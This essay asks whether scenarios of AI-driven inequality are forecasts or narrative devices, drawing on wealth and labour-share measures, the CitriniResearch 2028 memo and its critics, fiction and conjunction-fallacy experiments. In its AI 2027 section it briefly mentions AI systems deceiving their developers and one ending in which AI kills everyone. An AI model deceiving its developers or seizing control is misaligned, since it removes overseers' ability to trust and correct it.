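# Inequality in Scenarios of Advanced AI: Forecast or Storytelling Device?

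## What counts as inequality, and what counts as a forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change who earns and owns what. People who describe its future often imagine a few owners of the machines becoming very rich, and a large group whose work nobody needs. This scenario appears in fiction, investors' newsletters, economists' papers and central bankers' speeches. Some people mean it as a prediction, while others use it as a vivid backdrop or a way to think through a bad case. Telling these uses apart takes some care with the words "inequality" and "forecast".

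CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is an investment newsletter's memo, published in early 2026 but written as if in June 2028. In its scenario, the owners of the computing power that runs AI have grown enormously rich, while office workers have lost their jobs to software and taken worse-paid ones. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, reports how economists and other groups answered a long questionnaire. The median economist expected the wealthiest tenth of US households to hold 75% of all household wealth in 2050, up from 71.2% in 2023.

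Both point towards more inequality. But the newsletter's preface calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", so a calm 2028 would not show that it was wrong. The economists' forecast will be off by some number of percentage points, possibly a small one. The memo is also mostly about jobs and pay, while the 75% figure is about ownership.

### Four things the word covers

Income is what a household receives over a year, and wealth is what it owns at one moment, minus its debts. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, Barr (2026) notes that labour income is the largest component of income, and that wealth compounds when owners reinvest their returns. This is why wealth is much more unequally distributed than income. The poorest fifth of US households received about 3% of all income in 2024, while the entire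 bottom half holds about the same share of wealth.

"Inequality" can also mean the gap between countries, usually in average income, or differences in who can get a useful technology and how good a version they get. Either can grow or shrink without a matching change in income or wealth inequality within a country.

To see how these can come apart, it helps to have two measures. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. To calculate it, take every pair of people, find the gap between the two, average the gaps and divide by twice the mean:

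G = (Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (2n²μ)

Here n is the number of people, xᵢ is what person i has, and μ is the mean. The top 10% wealth share is the fraction of all household wealth that the wealthiest tenth of households hold.

Suppose a country has ten households. Five earn $40,000 a year and five earn $80,000. Nine have $100,000 each in wealth, and the tenth, one of the higher earners, has $900,000. Only that household can afford an expert business adviser. Then a firm it owns builds an AI adviser that costs almost nothing to use. All ten households use it, and it helps the lower earners most, so their pay rises to $60,000. The firm also sells the adviser abroad, and the rise in the firm's value adds $1.2 million to the owner's wealth. The firm pays no dividend, so the owner's recorded income stays at $80,000. A poorer country that used to sell such advice by telephone loses the trade, and its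 average income falls from $30,000 to $25,000.

| | Before | After | Inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Households with an expert adviser | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | falls |
| Gini coefficient of income | 0.17 | 0.07 | falls |
| Top 10% wealth share | 50% | 70% | rises |
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.40 | 0.60 | rises |
| Average income, relative to the poorer country | 2 times | 2.8 times | rises |

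The numbers are invented, and different ones would give a different pattern. The example shows only that someone can report any single row accurately and still mislead readers.

The two camps in the debate often have different measures in mind. Those who expect concentration reason that machines will replace labour and that few people own the machines, so income that used to reach households as wages will go to a small group as profit. Barr adds a reason to expect few owners: firms with more data and computing power have an advantage in AI, and leading firms can use their own AI to develop the next model faster. Those who expect wider access reason that technologies become cheap, that competition forces firms to pass the savings on, and that AI tutoring and programming are worth most to people who could never hire a tutor or programmer. The camps disagree about how completely machines will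 replace people and whether AI firms will have to compete on price, but their other claims may be compatible. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected both the top tenth's share of wealth and the median household's real income to rise, and to rise further if AI advances quickly.

### What the measures miss

The top 10% wealth share can miss wealth becoming more concentrated within the top tenth, which matters for AI. The newsletter's story is roughly that founders of AI companies gain at the expense of well-paid lawyers and programmers, many of whom are in the top tenth themselves. A few people could therefore amass immense fortunes without the survey's number changing much.

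The top tenth's measured share also depends on the source. Barr, citing the Federal Reserve's own accounts, put it at 59%, while the survey's figure of 71.2% comes from Our World in Data, a website that compiles statistics. Comparing the economists' 75% with Barr's figure would suggest a rise of sixteen points, when the economists expected a rise of less than four.

Much of the writing on AI instead uses the labour share, which is the part of national income that pays for work, and the capital share, which is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and firms. These measures suit worries about automation, because when a machine takes over a paid task, income may move from labour to capital. Their link to inequality is indirect, though. If every household owned an equal slice of the machines, a rising capital share would make incomes more equal. The labour share also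 hides differences among workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the best-known series, points out that the measure includes the pay of both a highly paid chief executive and a low-wage worker.

Published labour shares differ even for the same quarter. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by DiSalvo and York, puts employees' pay and benefits at 50.4% of gross domestic income, the total income from production, in the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure was 53%. Neither figure is wrong, because the first covers the whole economy and the second only the nonfarm business sector, which accounts for about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP), according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That sector excludes farms, government, non-profit institutions and households, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay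 to themselves. Excluding this rent raises the labour share, since nobody earns a wage from it, while excluding government and non-profits lowers it, because most of what they produce consists of their employees' pay.

The Bureau also adds an estimate for the self-employed, which requires judgement. An electrician who works 2,000 hours for herself and clears $100,000 has earned partly a wage and partly a return on her van and tools, and nobody records the split. The Bureau assumes that she earns the same hourly wage as the average employee in her sector. If that wage is $40, then $80,000 counts as labour income and $20,000 as capital income. If it is $55, her labour income is $110,000 and her capital income is a loss of $10,000. The Bureau's totals for the self-employed showed negative capital income in 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the economists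 Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin attributed about a third of the long decline in the labour share to this assumption.

Capital's share is not simply everything left after labour's share, because the remainder also includes depreciation and some taxes. DiSalvo and York take their figures straight from the national accounts, though one might expect them to prefer measures on which capital looks modest, since they work for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours lighter taxes on investment. Of each dollar of gross domestic income, nearly 17 cents went to owners as profit after tax, interest and rent, and 6.7 cents went to the self-employed and partners. Almost another 17 cents covered depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and nearly 10 cents went in taxes on production and company profits. With depreciation and those taxes removed, capital's share is between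 22.6% and 31.7%, depending on how one treats the self-employed. Whether to remove them depends on the question. The Bureau advises subtracting depreciation when asking what workers can consume, and keeping it when comparing pay with productivity. The choice could matter a good deal for AI, because data centres full of chips that quickly become obsolete would raise depreciation and so shrink labour's share of gross income, without that in itself making owners richer.

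Mixing the series can create a false trend. In the newsletter's memo, labour's share "of GDP" falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028. The 56%, like the memo's 64% for 1974, fits the Bureau's nonfarm business series. Comparing it with the 50.4% figure would suggest that more than half of the imagined ten-point fall had already happened by mid-2026, while comparing it with the Bureau's 53% would suggest that only about three points had.

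### Scenario, forecast, conditional forecast

A scenario describes a possible course of events, with or without a stated probability. Barr's speech contains two, one in which gains are concentrated and one in which they are shared, and he says nobody can yet tell which is more likely. Such scenarios help people prepare, but they are not evidence that the events will occur.

A forecast is a claim about the future with a date, a measurable outcome and a probability, so that someone can score it later. Meeting that standard requires attention to detail. Karger and colleagues told respondents which data source would settle the wealth question and asked for a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 10% chance that the true value would fall below the low figure and a 10% chance that it would exceed the high one. Even so, their question referred to the wealthiest individuals while the explanation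 beneath it described households, an error they acknowledge in a footnote.

A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if some condition holds. The median economist in the survey expected the top tenth to hold 80% of wealth in 2050 if AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The same economists gave that rapid progress an average probability of 14%. Quoting the 80% without the 14% presents a conditional forecast as a prediction the economists did not make. The five-point difference between 75% and 80% also shouldn't be read as the effect of AI, because a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from a slower one in other ways too, as Karger and colleagues caution about their employment forecasts. If the condition never comes true, the conditional forecast can't be checked.

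### Four tests

Four tests help separate a forecast of inequality from a story that needs inequality for its plot. A claim that fails some of them may still be true, but other people have less reason to believe it.

One test of a forecast is whether it names a mechanism. "AI will make the rich richer" doesn't, but "Firms will replace staff with software, and shareholders will keep the savings" does, so a sceptic can check whether firms are cutting staff and whether customers end up with the savings instead.

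A forecast has a probability and a date. The newsletter's memo has a date, an unemployment rate of 10.2% and a stock market 38% below its peak, but it gives no probability for any of them. Such precise figures make a scenario more convincing but no more likely, so it is easy to mistake for a forecast.

To test whether a scenario forecasts rising inequality, a reader can remove the characters, the invented headlines and the sense of one disaster leading to the next, then check whether the rest still implies that inequality will grow. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as breaking news and frightened thousands of listeners. The comparison is a little unfair, since a fictional story can contain a sound economic argument, but the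 fictional presentation is the right part to remove.

The last test is whether the author would have reported the opposite result. CitriniResearch says it chose its scenario because others had "relatively underexplored" it, which is a good reason for an investor. But the memo's existence is not evidence of how probable its events are, because a newsletter would probably not have written about a 2028 in which wages and wealth shares stayed about the same. A statistical agency, by contrast, has to publish its figures whichever way they move. In early November 2026, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that it would publish its revised third-quarter productivity figures on 8 December.

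## How published AI scenarios portray inequality

Most stories about an unequal future treat inequality as the outcome. In CitriniResearch's memo, inequality also causes the disaster, because the economy collapses when income moves from people who spend it to people who mostly don't. James Van Geelen, the firm's founder, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, made up all the memo's events after February 2026, but they put them in a careful causal order, so readers can check each step.

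### The Citrini memo step by step

The story starts in late 2025, when AI coding tools improve so much that a good programmer can copy a typical business application within weeks. Companies that rent software can now threaten to build their own, and one buyer in the memo gets a 30% discount this way. Software firms respond by cutting staff and spending the savings on AI. Their customers cut staff too, which reduces the software firms' revenue further because they charge per user. A customer that cuts 15% of its workforce cancels 15% of its licences.

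The memo describes an imaginary company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by $15 million. In the story, a recession doesn't slow AI spending because firms buy AI to save money, so they buy more of it when times are bad.

Meanwhile, AI agents that shop for consumers hurt companies that depend on customers being too busy to compare prices. The agents switch insurers every year, check twenty delivery apps for the lowest fee, and pay in digital currencies to avoid the 2–3% charge on card payments. These companies also lay people off.

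In CitriniResearch's memo, the people who lose their jobs are mostly well paid. One is a product manager who earned $180,000 and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, where newcomers like her push down existing drivers' pay. In this scenario, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. Companies that sell to consumers then cut more staff. CitriniResearch calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the rest of the economy.

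The trouble then spreads to the financial system. Software firms default on loans that life insurers have funded with ordinary people's savings, and markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Investors have begun to doubt that even borrowers with excellent credit will repay their mortgages. Outside the United States, India loses its software exports and the rupee falls by 18%, while Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips, do well. According to a translation of the memo's ending on the news site ChainCatcher, federal tax revenue is 12% below the official projection, protesters have blocked the doors of AI companies for three weeks, and founders have fortunes far larger than those of the late nineteenth century.

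The crash depends on the gains from AI being split unequally. If the owners of AI spent or invested their gains as readily as the workers had spent their wages, total spending would hold up and the loop would stop. The same would happen if the laid-off workers owned enough of the computing power to replace their pay. Yet the scenario covers software contracts and insurers' offshore subsidiaries in great detail while giving little support for its claim that the gains go to a few owners who don't spend them.

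The memo also includes middlemen's losses but leaves some of the matching gains out of household budgets. In its scenario, shopping agents push estate agents' commissions from at least 2.5% to under 1%, which gives the buyer of a $500,000 house at least $7,500 more to spend. Delivery drivers keep 90–95% of the fee.

### Why the market fell

CitriniResearch published the memo on Sunday 22 February 2026. The social media post that launched it got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that on Monday the Dow Jones index fell by 821 points, IBM's shares fell by nearly 13% and those of the investment firm KKR fell by 9%.

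It is uncertain whether the memo caused the fall. Hybrid Horizons, in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend*, says that The Wall Street Journal named the memo as a key accelerant of investors' anxiety. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously said that the dip "may have been" the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. Krugman thought the memo may have played a role, but noted that investors had other reasons to be nervous. The Supreme Court had just ruled against most of President Trump's tariffs, Trump had announced new ones, and people feared a US attack on Iran. Brady (2026) noted that the new tariffs took effect on the Tuesday. The share prices don't settle the question either, since the memo mentions KKR as a lender exposed to software firms but doesn't mention IBM.

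Even if the memo did cause the fall, that would show that a story with no new facts can influence traders, but it would not make the story more likely to come true.

### What the critics disputed

Krugman accepts that AI could destroy some industries quickly, as streaming destroyed video rental shops, but he disputes that a recession would follow. He argues that if AI makes an industry more productive, its prices fall and its customers have more money to spend elsewhere, which offsets the reduced spending by people who lost their jobs. He could not think of a technology that had caused a general slump while it was spreading. The technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended.

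Krugman allowed an exception if the losers were deep in debt, because they would then have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence for this, but the second half of CitriniResearch's memo is largely about debt, both the software firms' loans and the $13 trillion that households owe on their homes. The disagreement is therefore about how many borrowers would lose their income at around the same time, for which CitriniResearch invented figures and Krugman gave none.

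Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the trading firm's strategist Frank Flight, is a longer reply that begins with how fast AI will spread. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve: slowly at first while they are expensive, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Flight found that the share of working-age Americans using AI daily at work was stable, and that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. These findings are good evidence about early 2026 but weaker evidence about 2028, because the early part of an S-curve also looks flat.

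Flight also argues that a firm will replace a worker only if the computing power needed for the job costs less than the worker's wage. If every firm tries to replace workers at once, demand for chips and electricity pushes up the price of computing until people are cheaper for some tasks.

How soon this limit would take effect depends on how much cheaper AI is to begin with, and the memo gives two very different examples. In one, an AI agent that costs $200 a month does the job of the product manager, who costs $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month. The price of computing could rise 75-fold before she became the cheaper option. In the other, the imaginary company spends an extra $15 million on AI to save $30 million in pay, so a doubling in the price would wipe out the saving. Flight's limit would be a serious obstacle to the story at the second ratio but nearly irrelevant at the first.

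Flight also appeals to an identity in national accounting:

Y = C + I + G + NX

Here Y is output, C is consumption, I is investment, G is government spending and NX is exports minus imports. Suppose output rises from 100 to 110 while consumption falls from 70 to 65. Investment, government spending and net exports must then rise from a total of 30 to 45. Somebody is buying the extra output, so output can't boom indefinitely without demand. This is a good objection to "Ghost GDP" as a lasting condition, but a weaker one to the crash, because the memo's economy is already shrinking by the second quarter of 2027 and heavy spending on data centres could account for the growth before then.

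Finally, Flight argues that owners spend their profits too, though they consume a smaller part of their income than workers do. For example, if $100 moved from wages to profits, workers might spend $90 less, while owners spent $40 more on themselves and put $45 into new data centres. Total spending would fall by only $5. Flight thinks spending would collapse only if firms adopted AI much faster and replaced nearly all labour, while computing power was plentiful, few investments were worth making and the government did not respond.

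In that example demand barely changes, but the owners now have a data centre and the workers have lost $100. The reply rebuts the claim that the economy will crash but does little to rebut the claim that inequality will rise. Flight accepts that labour's share of income could collapse if firms could replace nearly everyone at a stable cost. Krugman's argument also leaves room for rising inequality, because lower prices can keep total spending up while some people lose their careers.

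### What the critics may have missed

Some readers thought the critics had dismissed the memo too easily. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong sided with the critics but later came to think a subtler version of the memo could hold up. Armstrong's correspondents compared the present to the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation when output per person grew and wages stagnated. Bank of America Institute analysts had also written that profits were "gaining ground versus wages".

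Ma (2026), in *The record gap between corporate profits and worker pay*, reports a calculation by Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, that US corporate profits have risen from 8% of GDP in 1982 to 15.85%. The comparison probably exaggerates the trend, since 1982 was a recession year, when profits tend to be low. Much of the rise also came before the current generation of AI, so AI can't have caused that part. But the rise shows that owners can gain on workers for decades without mass unemployment or a collapse in demand.

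ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* builds on this idea with a "light" scenario in which unemployment doesn't rise but the returns to labour keep declining. The scenario is undramatic, and it requires far fewer things to go wrong than the memo's does.

The economist Raghuram Rajan and the law student Akhil Rajan, in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, think the memo is too pessimistic about the speed of change. Automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept her job until the 1980s. They also think the memo is in some ways not pessimistic enough. If a few AI companies pull far ahead of their rivals, they can charge high prices, and most of the gains will go to their shareholders and few remaining employees. If the leading models are about equally good, competition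 will keep AI cheap and the benefits will reach everyone who buys goods and services, though many office workers may still lose their jobs. The Rajans think current trends make the competitive case more likely. In their account, how unequal the outcome is depends on market structure, which the memo barely discusses.

### Checking the memo's claims for 2026

The memo contains several claims about 2026, and it is now possible to check them.

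| Claim in the memo | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Job openings fall below 5.5 million (a headline dated October) | 7.7 million in October |
| White-collar openings collapse | Finance and professional services led October's openings |
| The S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 in October | 7,727.60 on 28 October |
| ServiceNow, a software company, loses 18% of its share price after its third-quarter results | It lost more than 18% that evening, and more than 24% the next day |
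| Output per hour grows at rates not seen since the 1950s | Up 2.1% on the year in the third quarter |

The claims about jobs were wrong by a wide margin. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) puts openings 40% higher than the memo does. Because the official numbers come out several weeks late, a headline from October might refer to August, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) puts August openings at 7.2 million. It also shows that layoffs changed little in September. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reports that the share of jobs that were vacant rose to its highest since May 2024, and the increase came from the kinds of work that disappear in the memo.

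The Chinese financial site 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3净利润同比下滑近45%至2.77亿美元 股价盘后跌超18%* (2026) reported that ServiceNow's shares fell just over 18% after hours, the same number the memo had predicted, but the mechanism described in the memo hardly operated. In the memo, growth in new contracts drops from 23% to 14% because customers have fewer employees and can build software themselves. In reality, revenue grew by 20.5% and the company raised its sales target for AI products, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026). Profits disappointed mainly because of lower interest income and the debt costs of buying a security company, as 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* explains. Investors also disliked a forecast that growth in contracted revenue would slow from 20.5% to 18.5%, which is a small move in the memo's direction.

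The productivity boom didn't arrive either. The Bureau's figure of 2.1% is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

The CitriniResearch memo was roughly right about share prices and wrong about workers. That combination could still widen the wealth gap, because richer households own most shares, but the memo told a different story. The rest of the memo is untested. Its crash comes in late 2027 and depends on mass layoffs in 2026, so the dates will probably be wrong, but nobody has yet seen how mass layoffs of professionals would affect mortgages.

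### AI 2027 and the "permanent underclass"

Inequality matters much less to the plot of *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, than the race between the United States and China and the AI systems that deceive their developers. The scenario has two endings. In one, the AI kills everyone, so the distribution of income no longer matters. In the other, developers slow down and keep control. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, ends poverty, but people with the right investments become far richer than everyone else, billionaires become trillionaires, and the tiny group that controls the AI has even more power than they do.

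The story would work without those trillionaires. The authors included them because they thought cheap, obedient AI would make its owners very rich even if everyone else had enough. The passage is therefore better evidence of what the authors expect than a gap required by the plot would be, though they give no probability for it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* that the scenario relies on narrative technique rather than forecasting. He supposes that the darker ending requires eight separate events, generously gives each a 5% chance, and multiplies them to get about 4 in 100 billion. The 5% is a guess, and the events are not independent, because an AI good enough to speed up AI research makes several of the later ones more likely. The calculation also applies only to one exact chain of events. Wealth could become more concentrated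 in many ways that involve none of the eight, so we can learn little about inequality from the low probability of this story.

In the AI industry, the popular version of the unequal future is the "permanent underclass". The writer Jasmine Sun described it in a New York Times essay, which City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes and disputes. In this scenario, people have a few years left to build wealth before machines can do all work. After that, nobody can earn their way up, so the rich stay rich and everyone else lives on welfare. Sun wrote that most of her acquaintances in the AI industry believe "the median person is screwed". She also said that most economists and AI experts don't expect this.

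Her remark is useful evidence of what some insiders believe. They know the technology well, but that doesn't make them experts on taxes, politics or who will own shares in 2050. The idea is also a story that suits its audience, in which an opportunity will soon close but listeners can still take it by working hard at a start-up now.

City Journal argues that human wants are unlimited, so workers whom machines replace will always find something else to do. This holds if people remain better or cheaper than machines at some tasks. The underclass story assumes they won't, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether to assume full automation. City Journal then describes its own dark scenario, in which politicians panic, pay people not to work, and so create the underclass they feared. It cites evidence that trials of cash payments tend to reduce work by small amounts, and that larger programmes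 have larger effects. This is a reasonable point about incentives, but it matters little if employers no longer need most people.

### Unequal futures in fiction

The pattern is much older than AI. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller to the distant future finds that humanity has split into two species: the delicate Eloi, who live above ground, and the Morlocks, who tend machines below it and eat the Eloi. He concludes that the Eloi descend from the owners of his own time and the Morlocks from the workers. Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) puts the planners in towers and the workers in a city underground.

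In later works, machines make the workers unnecessary. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), engineers and managers run automated factories while everyone else lives across the river. They have decent homes and appliances, but they miss having useful work. Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) begins with software that gives fast-food workers instructions through a headset, and ends with most Americans unemployed and living in bleak public housing. Brain also describes a community in Australia with the same machines, but there every citizen owns a share of them and lives well. In the film *Elysium* (2013), the rich live on a space station with machines that cure any disease, while everyone else is stuck on a ruined Earth.

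The two societies in *Manna* differ because they have different ownership rules, so the story gives inequality a cause that an economist could dispute. In *Elysium*, the rich withhold a cure that seems to cost almost nothing to provide. The film gives no good reason for this, but the plot requires it because the hero would otherwise have nothing to fight for.

Inequality is useful to writers because it creates conflict and gives characters something to want. It also lets a writer represent an abstract process as a villain, and it is easy to film, with the rich in towers and the poor in tunnels. A world where everyone's income grows by 3% a year offers none of these advantages, so writers who imagine shared abundance usually have to find conflict elsewhere. In *Star Trek*, humans have largely abolished poverty, and the conflict comes from hostile empires and strange planets. Iain M. Banks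 set many of his novels about the Culture, a society where machines provide everything, at its borders with less fortunate societies.

The number of unequal futures in fiction is poor evidence about the real one. If nine out of ten writers would choose an unequal setting whether or not inequality was going to rise, we learn nothing about whether it will rise from finding that nine out of ten novels have such a setting.

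A content analysis suggests that inequality may not be the main theme of AI scenarios. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear: longer lives with losing our humanity, freedom from work with becoming obsolete, machines that satisfy our desires with people no longer needing each other, and power over others with machines rebelling. The gap between rich and poor is not one of these categories. It comes in through the fear of obsolescence and the hope for power, which may be why it so often appears as background.

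### Optimistic scenarios and their authors

Scenarios of abundance deserve the same scrutiny. Within days of the Citrini memo, the newsletter writer Bloch (2026) published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, an optimistic counterpart also dated 30 June 2028. In it, unemployment is 3.1% and the market barely reacts. Bloch argues that pessimists have been wrong for two centuries about how economies adjust. That is a serious argument, but his invented unemployment figure does no more to support it than the memo's 10.2% did to support its own.

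The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the optimistic case in a May 2026 essay by its partner David George, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*. George calls the permanent underclass a new version of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. Farm machinery eliminated about a third of US employment, and the workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. The country lost about a million bookkeepers to spreadsheets but gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. George also cites recent studies, including surveys in which more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years.

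George has been right about total employment so far, but the totals don't show who lost out. The bookkeepers who lost their jobs were not necessarily the people who became analysts. George does address an awkward finding by Stanford researchers that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to others. He replies that they also found entry-level jobs growing where AI assists workers. But these studies measure employment, and a country can have full employment while its profits go to fewer and fewer people.

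In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the owners of a technology make the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, so AI will end up in everyone's hands. He is probably right that AI will be widely used, but wide access does not imply wide ownership, and a company's founders can become extremely rich by selling a product to billions of customers.

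Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions in AI companies, which could suffer if the public came to see AI as a destroyer of jobs. Lichtenberg points this out and adds, correctly, that it doesn't make the argument wrong. Pessimists have interests too, since CitriniResearch sells investment research and a memo that millions of people read is good publicity. Marcus complains that frightening scenarios serve as marketing for AI companies, making their products sound immensely powerful and helping them raise money.

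That may be one reason some AI companies do discuss the people who would lose out. An OpenAI policy paper from April 2026 describes the tax system and the safety net as dangerously unprepared and, as Fortune (2026) reports, compares the scale of its proposed reforms to the New Deal. Anthropic has written that the main challenge is making sure the gains are "widely shared", and it discusses scenarios ranging from modest growth to a doubling of output while wages collapse. These documents suggest that some of the people with the most to gain from AI take the prospect of an unequal future seriously, though they are also well placed to influence any new taxes on AI.

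The economist David Autor argues that AI could help restore middle-class jobs by letting people with less training do more expert work. He describes this as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

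## What experiments show about stories and probability

Autor, Barr and CitriniResearch all told readers that they were describing possibilities. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people separate the description of a possible event from a judgement of its probability. People often do this badly, though the evidence is more mixed than popular accounts suggest.

### Details that make an event seem likelier

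A detailed event can't be more probable than a less detailed version of the same event. Rain tomorrow is at least as probable as rain and thunder tomorrow, because every day with both is a day with rain. In symbols:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of two things to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was also active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it.

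Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller, but she does sound like a feminist, so adding that she is a feminist makes the statement fit her better. When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. Statistical training helped when the comparison was obvious. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when they rated just the two statements. But when the statements appeared in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it.

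Tversky and Kahneman also tested professionals on the kind of event that scenarios describe. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 people, most of them analysts who made forecasts for a living. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion made the story less probable but gave the suspension a cause, so the forecasters found it easier to believe.

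None of these forecasters contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. They were also right that the event was very unlikely. But people usually encounter scenarios one at a time too. Someone who reads CitriniResearch's memo doesn't also estimate the chance that unemployment will exceed 10% in 2028 for any reason.

Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Tversky and Kahneman asked 171 students to rank the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When that finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. But a killing with that motive can't be more probable than a killing for any reason, including revenge or self-defence. Giving the owners of AI a motive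 for hoarding its benefits may likewise make a novelist's story more convincing.

### Imagining an event, and dividing it up

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Students who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Carroll then asked 93 students to imagine a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the imagined event, but this made no difference, so they didn't seem to need an argument to be swayed.

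Emotion seems to matter too. In *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), 30 students imagined 90 future encounters with people they knew, some pleasant, some unpleasant and some neutral. The next day they imagined half of the encounters four times and the other half once, then rated how plausible each was on a scale from 1 to 5. Repetition raised the average rating from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant encounters and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones. The rating for neutral encounters rose only from 2.66 to 2.79, which could be due to chance.

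Students at first found the emotional encounters less plausible than the neutral ones, but repetition made the two kinds equally plausible. This was a small study of personal encounters, so it's a guess that beliefs about the economy work the same way. If they do, people who repeatedly hear predictions of mass unemployment or of AI curing cancer will come to find them more plausible. Repeating a forecast that incomes will grow slightly faster would raise its plausibility much less.

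Experts can make a related mistake when they think about many possibilities. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions about politics and economics for almost 20 years, usually asking them to divide their confidence among three possible outcomes. According to a summary by Collins, the experts barely did better than if they had given each outcome a 33% chance.

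In a separate set of exercises, Tetlock asked experts to consider possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. When the experts split broad possibilities into specific scenarios, the probabilities they gave added up to more than one, though only one of the scenarios could happen. The effect was strongest among the experts he called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are usually better forecasters than the "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. The foxes could see how each story might come true, so they gave it some probability without taking enough away from the others.

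For example, someone might think there is a 40% chance that AI will concentrate wealth and a 60% chance that it won't. An interviewer then describes four separate ways this concentration could happen, and the person gives each a 20% chance. Those estimates add up to 80%, and if the person still puts the chance of no concentration at 60%, the total is 140%. Describing four ways for AI to spread wealth would produce the opposite bias. People are therefore likely to overestimate whichever outcome they have examined in more detail.

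### Whether people misunderstood the question

Some psychologists think that the people who got the Linda problem wrong were sensibly answering a different question. Listeners normally assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something, but Linda's description is irrelevant to the mathematical answer, because the conjunction rule holds for anybody. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that people therefore take "probable" to mean something that makes the description relevant, such as "plausible".

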